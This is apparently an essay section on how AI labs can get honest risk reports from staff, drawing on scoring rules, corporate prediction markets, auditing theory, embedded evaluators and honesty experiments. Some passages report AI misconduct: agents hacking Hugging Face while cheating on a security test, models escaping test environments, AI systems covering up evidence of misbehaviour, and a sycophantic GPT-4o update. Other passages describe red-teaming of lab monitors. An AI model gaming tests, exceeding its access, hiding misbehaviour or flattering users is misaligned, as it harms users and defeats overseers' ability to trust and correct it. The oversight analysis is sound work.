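The rule also rewards her for investigating. If she could find out the result beforehand, she would collect the full $10,000, which is $2,100 more than she averages with a 30% forecast. *Contracts for acquiring information* (2021) considers an employer who can't see how an expert gathered her data. With no limits on the contract, the usual solution is to sell the expert the whole enterprise, so that she bears all the consequences of her findings. No evaluator could buy a frontier model or cover the harm it might do, so a lab has to use weaker incentives.

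These schemes usually assume, as *Elicitability* (2025) does, that the person reporting is risk neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average pay. An evaluator who dislikes uncertainty may report 50% to leadership even though she doesn't believe it, because that report guarantees her $7,500, which is $400 less than she would average by reporting honestly.

A more serious weakness is that small lies cost her almost nothing. Under this rule, a report that differs from her belief by d costs her $10,000 × d² on average. Suppose the lab requires stronger safeguards at a probability of 10% and she believes 12%. Reporting 9% would avoid the safeguards and cost her only $9 on average. The lab could instead tie the money to that decision by offering her a single bet that wins $9,000 if the model crosses the threshold and loses $1,000 if it doesn't. She should take it only if she thinks the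 chance is above 10%. If she believes 12%, turning it down costs her $200 on average.

Neither sum would sway the engineer in the earlier example who stood to lose a $100,000 launch bonus, so scoring rules work best on people with little else at stake in the answer.

Pay for individual accuracy may also discourage people from helping each other. *The Design of Information Acquisition and Sharing* (Migrow and Squintani, 2023) studies two division managers who each research their own market and tell the other what they found. When the markets are similar enough and research isn't too expensive, headquarters should tie each manager's pay to the other's results. A manager who skips the research still has to tell his colleague something, and the colleague makes a worse decision by combining this noise with his own good research. The manager who skipped the research does less damage to his own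 division because he can rely on his colleague's honest report. When the markets have little in common, or when a manager who did no research would admit it, each manager's pay should depend on his own results.

A lab could tie part of the pay of those who test a model for dangerous abilities to how well another team's safeguards hold up. The testers would then have a reason to share their findings in a form the other team could use.

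### Markets at Google, Ford and Koch

In a prediction market, employees trade a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Companies have hoped that management could learn bad news from these markets without any employee having to report it.

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) analyzed markets at Google, Ford and a basic-materials company they called Firm X, which they had identified as Koch Industries in an earlier version (2013). They compared the markets' mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) with that of in-house experts.

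| Company | Traders | Forecast the market competed with | Market's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,465 | Ranges that product managers set for demand | 27% lower |
| Ford | 902 | Official forecast of weekly vehicle sales | About 25% lower |
| Koch | 57 | Ranges and midpoints for economic figures | 8 to 9% lower |

Ford is the toughest comparison, because its experts' forecasts guided purchasing and production. The experts at Google and Koch were only helping to design the contracts and may not have tried as hard. But Ford also had the smallest sample, 78 forecasts, and a gap that large could have arisen by chance (p = 0.104).

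The companies spent little to get this accuracy. Google's prizes came to $10,000 a quarter, or between $25 and $100 per active trader. Ford gave out several $100 gift certificates, and Koch only publicized its best traders. This is some evidence that leadership need not pay heavily for what staff know, though few of these traders would have lost much by betting honestly.

A prize for the top trader alone would have encouraged people to bet on long shots, so Google converted winnings into raffle tickets. At Ford and Koch, the trading software was based on the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which pays each trader for improving on the previous price. With stakes scaled to $100, a trader who moves the price from 50% to 70% wins $34 if the event happens and loses $51 if it doesn't. She expects to gain from this trade if she believes the probability is 70%, and to lose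 if she believes it is 50%. A sponsor who opens such a market at 50% can lose at most $69, however many people trade.

Prices in Google's markets were too optimistic. After allowing for other pricing errors, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that contracts on the best outcome for the company sold for about 10 percentage points more than they turned out to be worth. In markets on whether projects would finish on time, the excess was 24 points. Project members and their friends made the more optimistic trades, while long-serving software engineers at headquarters tended to bet the other way and earned more.

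Some of this optimism may have been an attempt to impress management. But prices for good outcomes also rose by 3 or 4 points after a 2% rise in Google's share price, which looks more like an effect of mood than strategy. The bias had largely disappeared by the end of the two and a half years studied. Koch's markets showed almost no bias from the start, even with only 57 traders, but they were about events outside the company, such as commodity prices. If a lab let only a model's own team trade in a market on that model, to keep it confidential before release, it would exclude the kind of people who corrected the optimism at Google.

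Management sometimes used the prices. Google's market put poor odds on the company filling a senior post that it had been unable to fill for six quarters. An executive joked to the staff that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", then changed the search, and the company made the hire that quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four cases at different companies in which senior managers had a market closed or restricted after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a public debacle. The managers may have already known about the trouble and wanted to keep the news from spreading, or they may have preferred that nobody measure the project's quality in advance.

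### Forecasting inside AI companies

Google later used an internal prediction market, Gleangen, to forecast its own AI work. Schwarz launched it in 2020, and about 15,000 employees had placed a bet on it by late 2022, according to his *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024). In 2022, he and the leaders of Google's language-model teams ran a forecasting contest with prizes. Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which surprised Google's management much more than it surprised employees close to the company's own language models.

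Google's forecasting contest didn't help because its questions were the wrong ones. Employees forecast how large Google's next model would be and when it would reach Gmail, but Schwarz concluded that executives would have wanted the same forecasts about OpenAI and Microsoft. The managers who forecast Google's need for data centers mostly accepted that a prediction market would make their forecasts more accurate, but they cared more about having a process that other teams could follow and adjust.

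Schwarz also reports that Anthropic announced an internal market in 2024 with a "focus on decision-makers". No results from it seem to be public. In August 2026 the company polled 1,334 of its staff, and 91% expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Nobody gains by being right in a poll like this unless the company keeps each person's answer and scores it later.

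Employees can also make money from what they know by betting outside the company. The Information reported that four accounts on Polymarket, a public betting site, together made more than $13,000 by correctly betting that OpenAI would release a model by December 13, 2025. The bets raised suspicions of inside knowledge, but nobody had proved it. OpenAI has since barred its staff from betting on confidential information and fired someone who did, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). Outside betting gives an employee a reason to withhold a finding from the company until the market price has moved.

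A lab might also ask an AI system for the forecast. In 2024, Schwarz wrote that AI forecasts were much less accurate than a human crowd's. By July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had reported founders' claims that their systems beat the public betting markets, including one said to have turned $35 into $2 million. Even if these claims are true, an AI forecaster would have only the information the lab gave it about an unreleased model, and the staff who know the model best would probably choose that information.

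### When a halt hides the outcome

Every formula so far can be applied only once the outcome is known. Suppose leadership asks the evaluator for the probability that a model will cause a serious incident within six months of release, and will halt the release if she reports 20% or more. If the release is halted, nobody learns whether the model would have caused an incident, so her forecast cannot be scored.

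If a forecaster gets nothing when the release is stopped, the Brier rule pays her to understate the danger. Suppose she believes the risk is 30%. An honest report stops the release and earns her nothing, while a report of 19% lets it go ahead and earns her about $7,800 on average. Decision markets, in which people bet on what will happen if a company takes some decision, have the same problem. They refund all bets if the company decides against it, so a trader whose warning stops a release earns nothing for the warning.

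The lab could instead pay the evaluator a flat $8,400 for a halt, which is what she would expect to earn from a release if her estimate were exactly 20%. She would then prefer a halt if her estimate were above 20% and a release if it were below. But she would earn the same for reporting 25% as for 95%, so leadership would learn only whether her estimate was above or below 20%. If she started with a 30% estimate, her gain from finding out the truth would also fall from $2,100 to $1,120.

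Another fix theorists propose is to give every option a small chance of going ahead, whatever the forecast. A company could do that with a product feature, but it would be indefensible to release a model that its own staff think dangerous just to score a forecast.

It makes more sense to bet on something that leadership will observe whatever it decides. Ford had employees bet on whether proposed car features would appeal to focus groups, and it eventually showed every feature to a focus group, so it never had to cancel a bet. It later said that it had dropped an in-car vacuum cleaner and a branded bike carrier because of the trading. A lab can likewise finish testing a model that it has decided not to release. The forecast is then about a test score rather than real-world harm, so the lab has to choose a test that is a good proxy for that harm. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible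 States* (2025) addresses this kind of choice by comparing how well different facts, when written into a contract, motivate an expert to investigate.

### Disasters too rare to score

Scoring would have paid almost the same on average for the highest and lowest estimates of shuttle risk, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Under the $10,000 Brier rule, an engineer who believed the first figure and reported the second would lose about a dollar on average. The misreport would also have been hard to detect quickly from the flight record, because if the true risk was 1 in 100, the shuttles had a 79% chance of completing the 24 missions before the Challenger disaster without a loss.

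A logarithmic rule penalizes false confidence more heavily. After a disaster, someone who had put its probability at 1 in 100,000 would lose two and a half times as much as someone who had put it at 1 in 100. But the lab could collect this penalty only after the disaster, possibly from someone who had left years earlier.

A lab can score people's forecasts of smaller events that happen often, such as safeguards failing in testing. NASA, for example, could have had its engineers forecast cracked turbine blades. A good record on common failures is a reason to listen to someone about rare ones, though it doesn't prove that they can judge a risk nobody has yet seen.

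### Judgments that nobody can check

Some judgments evaluators make can never be checked against a measured result, such as whether a model seemed to be holding back during a test. Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports compare with those of others who saw the same thing. Suppose two evaluators read the same transcripts, and each gets $100 whenever their answers match. If each thinks there is a 70% chance that the other reached the same judgment, each expects to earn $70 per transcript when both report honestly, but would earn $100 if both always answered "no".

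More careful versions of peer prediction subtract the rate at which two evaluators agree across unrelated transcripts, so that giving the same answer every time earns nothing. The evaluators can still coordinate on something easier than an honest reading, such as flagging every long transcript. Ford had a related problem when it began settling its feature markets on their own final prices instead of on focus groups. Traders then had to guess what other traders would think, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz left those markets out of their analysis. Schwarz reports that people at Google who sat within a few feet of each other tended to make similar bets. Evaluators who share an office and a manager might agree often enough to be paid well without reading the transcripts closely.

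## The case for checking capabilities instead of paying for honesty

A lab that doubts a team's claims about its model can run its own tests. If the tests are good enough, the team no longer knows anything about the model's capabilities that leadership doesn't, and leadership can pay the team only for its work rather than also rewarding it for honesty. Scoring people's forecasts requires a measured result anyway, so the lab may do better to spend that money on measurement.

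Checks also catch honest mistakes. An evaluator who mistakenly believes that a model can't do something will report that it can't, no matter how well the lab pays for honesty. OpenAI gives this as a reason for using outside testers, who provide "additional protections against self-confirmation".

### Whom to check

Checking every claim would be expensive, but economists worked out decades ago that it isn't necessary. The classic analysis is Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In the usual version, an investor puts money into a business whose profits only the owner can see, unless she pays to inspect the books. If she decides in advance which claims to inspect, her best arrangement looks like an ordinary loan. The owner owes a fixed sum, and she inspects only if he says he can't pay it, in which case she takes whatever she finds.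 He gains nothing by falsely claiming he can't pay, and she never pays to inspect a business that is doing well.

*Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (1984), by David Baron and David Besanko, applies similar reasoning to a regulator that sets prices for a monopoly, such as an electricity company. The company gains by exaggerating its costs, so the regulator should audit it only when it reports high costs, and penalize it if the audit finds low ones.

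In both cases, the checks apply to the claim a liar would make. In the earlier compute example, a team claims to need 100 units when it might need only 60. Suppose leadership can find out the true need by having someone else reproduce a small version of the run. If it checks every request for 100 and none for 60, each team asks for what it needs. If half the teams need only 60, the lab does better than under its best scheme without checks as long as a check uses less than 20 units of compute. If a quarter need only 60, the limit is about 13 units, because more teams ask for 100 and the lab has to check them all.

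Penalties let leadership check fewer requests. If a team caught exaggerating also lost 40 units from its next project, leadership could check only half the requests for 100 units, because a team that exaggerated would be as likely to lose 40 units as to gain 40.

The engineer who finds a hazard just before a launch is harder to check, because she can profit by not reporting it. In the earlier example, the lab had to pay $60,000 for a warning when an engineer who hid a hazard had a 20% chance of being caught, and nothing when the chance was 50%. But the lab would have to check all engineers who report no hazard, and most of them haven't found one.

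If one team in ten finds a hazard, the lab can either pay that team $60,000 or check the nine silent ones. Checking is cheaper if it costs less than about $6,700 per silent team. This limit depends heavily on how common hazards are.

| Share of teams that find a hazard | Most the lab should spend on checks per silent team |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $6,700 |
| 1 in 100 | $600 |

The lab can check a random sample of the silent teams rather than all of them. If a thorough check always finds the hazard, checking three in eight silent teams raises the chance of discovery from 20% to 50%. With one hazard per ten teams, the lab could then spend up to about $17,800 on each check. If the check finds only half the hazards, the lab has to check three in four silent teams and can spend only about $8,900 on each check. If the check finds fewer than three hazards in eight, even checking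 every silent team can't raise the chance to 50%, so the lab would still have to pay some reward.

So checking works better for common problems and rewards work better for rare ones, at least when the lab would run the checks only to keep people honest. If the lab has to test every model anyway, those tests already deter some misreporting.

The lab also has to keep checking after the checks have worked. Once every team with a hazard reports it, checks on the remaining teams find nothing and start to look like a waste of money. If the lab then stops checking, teams can again gain by not reporting hazards.

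### What second looks have found

Outsiders who examine a lab's work have found problems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, also found several.

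Reviewers can also check whether a lab's evidence supports its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about overall risk.

None of this shows that anyone hid anything. The staff who built the monitoring may not have known about its weaknesses, and a successful attack by an outsider doesn't show whether they did. Leadership benefits from learning about the weaknesses either way. Checks may also improve work that nobody ends up checking. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2005 finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit.

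### Records and reviews inside the lab

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the controls the company has since adopted. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. OpenAI also monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools.

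Automatic logs could provide a check on staff reports, as this monitoring does on models. If a lab's systems record every evaluation run, a team can't quietly leave out the unfavorable ones, and leadership can see how much time and compute went into a test. But the logs need protection. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and urged labs to treat their recording tools as critical to security.

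Some laws already require labs to report on models they use internally. According to Charnock and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit quarterly summaries to the state. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to describe how they have used each model. Neither specifies which facts about internal use developers must disclose, so the people who write the summaries have a lot of discretion.

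Charnock and colleagues propose a more specific list. It includes scores on public benchmarks for every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, and the share of changes to the training system that a human expert reviews. They acknowledge that the most relevant benchmarks are hard to run reliably and take a lot of compute. Even so, an engineer would find it harder to skew a score that someone else could reproduce than to skew a written summary.

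In late September 2026, President Trump presented a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside review. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the accord encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since said its outside assessment program supports its commitments under the accord. Because the accord is voluntary, each company can still decide how much an auditor sees.

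### Evaluators who work inside the lab

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator can watch training and talk to the engineers, so she may learn about a problem before anyone writes a report on it.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By mid-October, Anthropic had also given six METR researchers employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that such a team would use most of its capacity just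 to keep up with the documents.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his point. Three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

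OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors. They have different tasks and quite different terms.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can talk to |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error; test the monitoring | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
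| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyze the internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the program did not meet Altman's commitment. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, was harsher and noted that OpenAI itself had called METR's assessment "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

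For leadership, the most serious restriction is on whom the assessors can talk to. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, says that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, added that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

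An engineer with an awkward finding may not want her employer to know that she is talking to an assessor. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed the company fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who have heard about the firings may keep quiet.

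People outside the labs have even less information. Holz's August 2026 *Science* editorial, *Who checks what AI can do?*, discussed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their research models had broken out of test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. He credited the labs for reporting this but said nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

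Letting one evaluator in only partly solves this problem. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn, but Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the published version omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other companies speed up. Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to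 its conclusions.

Redactions mostly hurt the public, since a lab's executives can read the full version. But the executives have no way to know how hard the evaluator looked.

### How hard the testers try

In theory, leadership's problem shrinks as its measurements improve. *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* (Zhang, 2025) uses a simple model to argue that an agent's informational rent, the extra he can earn from what only he knows, falls as the principal gets more precise signals about him. But the basic version of the model assumes that the agent can't manipulate those signals, whereas in an AI lab the staff who run a test largely determine its result.

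*Understanding AI Benchmarks* attributes a score to the model, its settings, the software around it and the method of grading. Changing any of these can change the score dramatically. A tester can limit how long the model may reason, withhold a useful tool or stop after the first few failures. She can then truthfully report that the model did not complete the task, while hiding how little effort she made. Leadership may find that as hard to detect as a hidden finding.

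Suppose one model in ten has a certain dangerous ability. A careful test finds the ability 90% of the time when it is there, and a casual test finds it 30% of the time. The chance that a model has the ability is about 1% after a careful test finds nothing, and about 7% after a casual test finds nothing. If leadership can't tell which kind of test it got, it may approve a release believing the risk is about 1% when it is about 7%.

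The lab could offer the tester a bounty for finding the ability. If a careful test takes her an extra $6,000 worth of effort and raises her chance of a find by only six percentage points, the bounty has to be $100,000 to make the extra care worthwhile. The lab then pays her $9,000 per test on average, which covers her effort and leaves her a rent of $3,000, even though the lab wanted to avoid paying rents to the team that built the model.

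A bounty that large might also tempt her to fake a result. The lab could reduce the temptation by planting a known dangerous ability in half the models it gives her, without telling her which. She would then find something much more often, so a bounty of about $18,000 would be enough, although the lab would still pay her $9,000 on average. Leadership could also use the planted abilities to measure how often she misses something, if they were about as hard to find as real ones.

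Logs are less useful for detecting poor testing than for detecting missing results. They can show that a tester made 200 attempts, but another expert has to judge whether the attempts were any good. A second team could repeat some of the tests from scratch, which is the best argument for separate evaluation teams, but its members would also need a reason to try hard.

Outside evaluators can also have reasons not to press a lab hard. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. OpenAI's program includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Nonprofits with their own funding are in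 a better position. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But even an evaluator that takes no money from a lab depends on the lab to invite it back.

### Who knows what to measure

Leadership has to know what to look for before it can check anything, and its engineers usually know more about that too. In *Information Elicitation in Agency Games*, Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024) studied when an agent would tell the principal about a useful measurement she hadn't thought of.

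In one model, the principal wants a task done but doesn't know what it will cost the agent. She names a price, and he does the task if his cost is lower. The agent knows of something measurable that helps predict the cost. He has to decide whether to tell her about it before he knows the result. If he does, she can verify the measurement and set a different price for each result.

In this invented example, a lab wants a team to attack a model's safeguards and values the work at $100,000. In half of all models, the written reasoning is easy to follow, and the job costs the team $10,000 or $30,000 of effort with equal probability. In the other half, the reasoning is hard to follow and the job costs more. Leadership knows the range of costs but has never thought of measuring how readable the reasoning is.

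| Cost of the job when reasoning is hard to follow | Team's average gain if it hides the measure | Team's average gain if it reveals the measure | Lab's average gain if hidden | Lab's average gain if revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 or $50,000 | $17,500 | $7,500 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| $70,000 or $80,000 | $5,000 | $7,500 | $35,000 | $45,000 |

When hard jobs cost $40,000 or $50,000, leadership that can't tell the models apart offers $50,000 for every job. The team makes a large profit on the easy jobs and doesn't want to reveal which ones they are. When hard jobs cost $70,000 or $80,000, leadership offers only $30,000, so the hard jobs don't get done. The team then gains by revealing the measure, because leadership will pay $80,000 for a job it can see is hard.

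Wang and colleagues found the same pattern more generally. The agent prefers to reveal a measure if it separates cheap tasks from expensive ones strongly enough, but may hide it otherwise. The principal is never worse off for knowing about it. When the agent can add random noise to the measurement, he often prefers a noisy version to full disclosure. This can benefit both sides, because an agent who would otherwise disclose nothing may be willing to share something imprecise.

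For a lab, this suggests that engineers will volunteer a new test when it would help them get difficult work funded, but are less likely to suggest one that would only reveal how easy their work is. The model concerns the cost of a task, not the danger of an AI system, so it doesn't cover an engineer who keeps quiet about a revealing test because it might delay a launch. She would have an even clearer reason to hide it, and leadership can't penalize her for failing a test it doesn't know exists.

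### What testers notice and tests miss

Evaluators learn some things that they never measure, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how hard it is for a system of checks to use such information. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also makes an engineer's unease about a model unlikely to reach the published report unless someone finds hard evidence for it.

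People can be right to feel uneasy about a model when the measurements are wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

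The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to back them up. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

The testers had already said what they thought, so there was no need to pay them for honesty, and checking them more closely would not have helped. A sycophancy test would have helped, but someone first had to take the complaint seriously enough to build one. OpenAI called the release the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over problems like this based on testers' judgment, even when the metrics looked good.

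## The case that staff report honestly when it is safe to do so

Expert testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off told OpenAI so, apparently without being offered a reward for bad news. Many researchers who study honesty at work would expect this, because they think most people dislike lying enough to give up money to avoid it. On this view, an engineer who hides a hazard is more likely to be afraid than greedy. A lab that agrees should spend less on rewards and do more to ensure that nobody suffers for reporting bad news.

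Experiments have measured the greed fairly well, at least for small sums. The evidence about fear comes mostly from aviation and hospitals.

### Lying when nobody can check

In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2012) had people roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. The researchers couldn't tell whether any individual had lied, but they could compare the reports with how often each number should come up. They estimated that 39% of participants were fully honest and about 20% lied as much as they could.

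The researchers could estimate the share of honest people because each person has a one-in-six chance of rolling the worst-paying number, and presumably only an honest person would report it. If everyone were honest, about 16.7% of people would report that number. If 39% were honest, about 6.5% would.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. They scored a group 0 if it earned what honest people would earn and 1 if everyone claimed the top prize. The average score was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die roll paid $1 per spot, honest people would average $3.50, people who always claimed a six would get $6, and a group with this score would average about $4.09.

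Larger prizes, up to a maximum of $50, made little difference to how much people cheated. People who made many reports in a row didn't learn to cheat more, and if anything they claimed less. Abeler and colleagues also cite several studies in which people who cheated at such tasks tended to cheat outside the laboratory too.

Researchers ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants to find out why people hold back from lying. The only explanations that fitted the results combined a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest. In one experiment, a computer made the random draw that participants had to report, so the researchers could later see who had lied. People lied less in that version, even though liars faced no consequences. By the same logic, a lab's automatic logs might make reports more honest even if leadership never used them to punish anyone.

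Another result is less encouraging for labs. When the chance of drawing the better-paid outcome rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who falsely claimed it rose by almost 30 percentage points, presumably because the claim looks less suspicious when most people draw that outcome. Similarly, if most tests for a dangerous ability find nothing, an evaluator who falsely reports finding nothing won't stand out.

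*Honest Lies* more sharply separates the desire to be honest from the desire to look honest. Participants predicted the outcomes of die rolls, then reported the rolls themselves, and were paid partly for the accuracy of their predictions. They could have earned the most by making a lopsided prediction and reporting rolls to match, but 95% gave up money to keep looking honest. Only 44% showed any preference for honesty itself. After making an honest-looking prediction, people cheated as much as that prediction allowed. If evaluators behave the same way, leadership can expect most of them to tell the truth when a lie would show, but fewer than half to do so when it wouldn't.

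### What honesty is worth to the company

The budgeting theory described earlier assumes that every manager exaggerates whenever it pays. *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan and colleagues, 2001) tested this assumption in three experiments. Participants played managers who knew a project's true cost and requested a budget for it. They often gave up money to report honestly or partly honestly, and they generally didn't lie more when lying paid more.

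Evans and colleagues measured honesty as the share of available slack that a manager chose not to take. We can use this measure to calculate what a company loses by assuming that managers will take all of it. Suppose a milestone is worth 120 units of compute to a lab, and the team is equally likely to need any amount from 80 to 120 units. Leadership could grant whatever the team requests. It could follow the standard theory and offer a flat 100 units, which the team will accept only if that is enough to do the work. Or it could grant any request up to 100 units.

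| Share of slack that teams decline | Lab's gain if it grants every request | Gain from a flat 100 | Gain if it grants requests up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Half | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Three-quarters | 15 | 10 | 13.75 |
| All | 20 | 10 | 15 |

The flat allowance is never better for the lab than the capped arrangement. Selfish teams will ask for the full 100 under the capped arrangement too, so the lab loses nothing by letting honest teams ask for less. Similarly, Evans and colleagues found that a modified contract that let managers be honest earned the company more than the contract that was best in theory. In this example, removing the cap benefits the lab only if teams decline more than two-thirds of the slack.

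A cap can also make people angry. Brunner and Ostermaier studied managers who blocked a profitable project by claiming that it cost more than the cap allowed. Both the manager and the company lost money, but some managers did it to retaliate against an owner whose cap showed distrust. When the owner had chosen the cap and the manager had to state the cost as a fact, managers blocked about 11% of the projects they could have blocked. They blocked a larger share when they could make an offer without stating a cost. If teams declined half the slack and blocked 11% of fundable projects, the lab's gain from capped requests in the table would fall from 12.5 to about 11.1, still more than 10.

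### Stating a fact or making an offer

A team asking for compute can make a factual claim that could be false, such as "The work needs 95 units", or an offer, such as "We'll do it if you let us have 95". *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals* (Douthit and Stevens, 2015) describes a 2008 experiment in which Rankin, Schwartz and Young compared these two kinds of request. Having to state the cost as a fact led people to pad their requests less when the boss had to accept, but made no difference when the boss could refuse. Questionnaires afterwards suggested that people who faced a possible refusal saw the request as a negotiation rather than a moral question.

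This would be bad news for labs, because executives can almost always refuse. But Douthit and Stevens suspected that participants in the earlier experiment had been thinking about fairness, since they could see how much the boss would earn. They reran the experiment and hid the boss's earnings from some participants. When the earnings were hidden, stating a fact strongly reduced slack, even though the boss could still refuse. When participants could see the earnings, the effect was weaker and only marginally significant.

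In a second experiment, Douthit and Stevens let the boss set the subordinate's salary. Subordinates took less slack when the salary was higher, but the savings didn't cover the cost of the raise. Subordinates were still more honest when they had to state a fact. Bosses were more likely to reject a request of the same size when it was made as a factual claim, even though rejecting it cost them money. Douthit and Stevens interpret this as a willingness to punish dishonesty.

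A capability report is usually closer to a factual claim than a compute request is. An evaluator who writes that a model failed 38 of 40 tasks can't easily think of that result as a bargaining position. But she may begin to if leadership treats the report as part of an argument about the release date. A lab could keep the report separate from that argument by having evaluators finish it before anyone discusses the launch with them.

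### Whether money makes people less honest

Some experiments suggest that paying people for honesty or for results can make them less willing to be honest for its own sake, an effect economists call crowding out.

Cardinaels and Yin (2013), in *Think Twice before Going for Incentives*, first had everyone work for a fixed salary and showed the bosses how some subordinates had reported their costs. The bosses then chose whether new subordinates would get the same fixed salary or a contract under which exaggeration paid less. The incentive contract reduced exaggeration, but subordinates who received it also inferred that others had been lying, which made them exaggerate more than they otherwise would have. This second effect appeared only when the bosses had been able to act on what they saw. Cardinaels and Yin suggest letting an outsider, such as a pay consultant, choose the contract. A lab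 that announced a bonus for honest reports just after a scandal would run the same risk, because its engineers would probably conclude that their colleagues had been hiding things.

Abeler and colleagues found no such effect of other people's behavior. When they shifted participants' beliefs about how others had reported by more than 20 percentage points, participants' own reports did not change significantly. But their participants made a single report to a researcher, and people in an office may care more about what their colleagues consider normal. *Honesty Is the Best Policy–When There Is Money in It* found that honest peers made people report more truthfully, but less so when incentive pay was strong. Stronger incentive pay also made reports less truthful overall, while the effectiveness of the audit team had no significant effect.

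People may also find it easier to lie for their team than for themselves. In experiments by Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012), managers reported less honestly when other employees shared the benefit of the slack. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that sharing makes a lie easier to justify. Engineers who exaggerate how much compute a project needs can usually tell themselves that the excess will help their colleagues, and a team-wide launch bonus would give them the same excuse for playing down a hazard.

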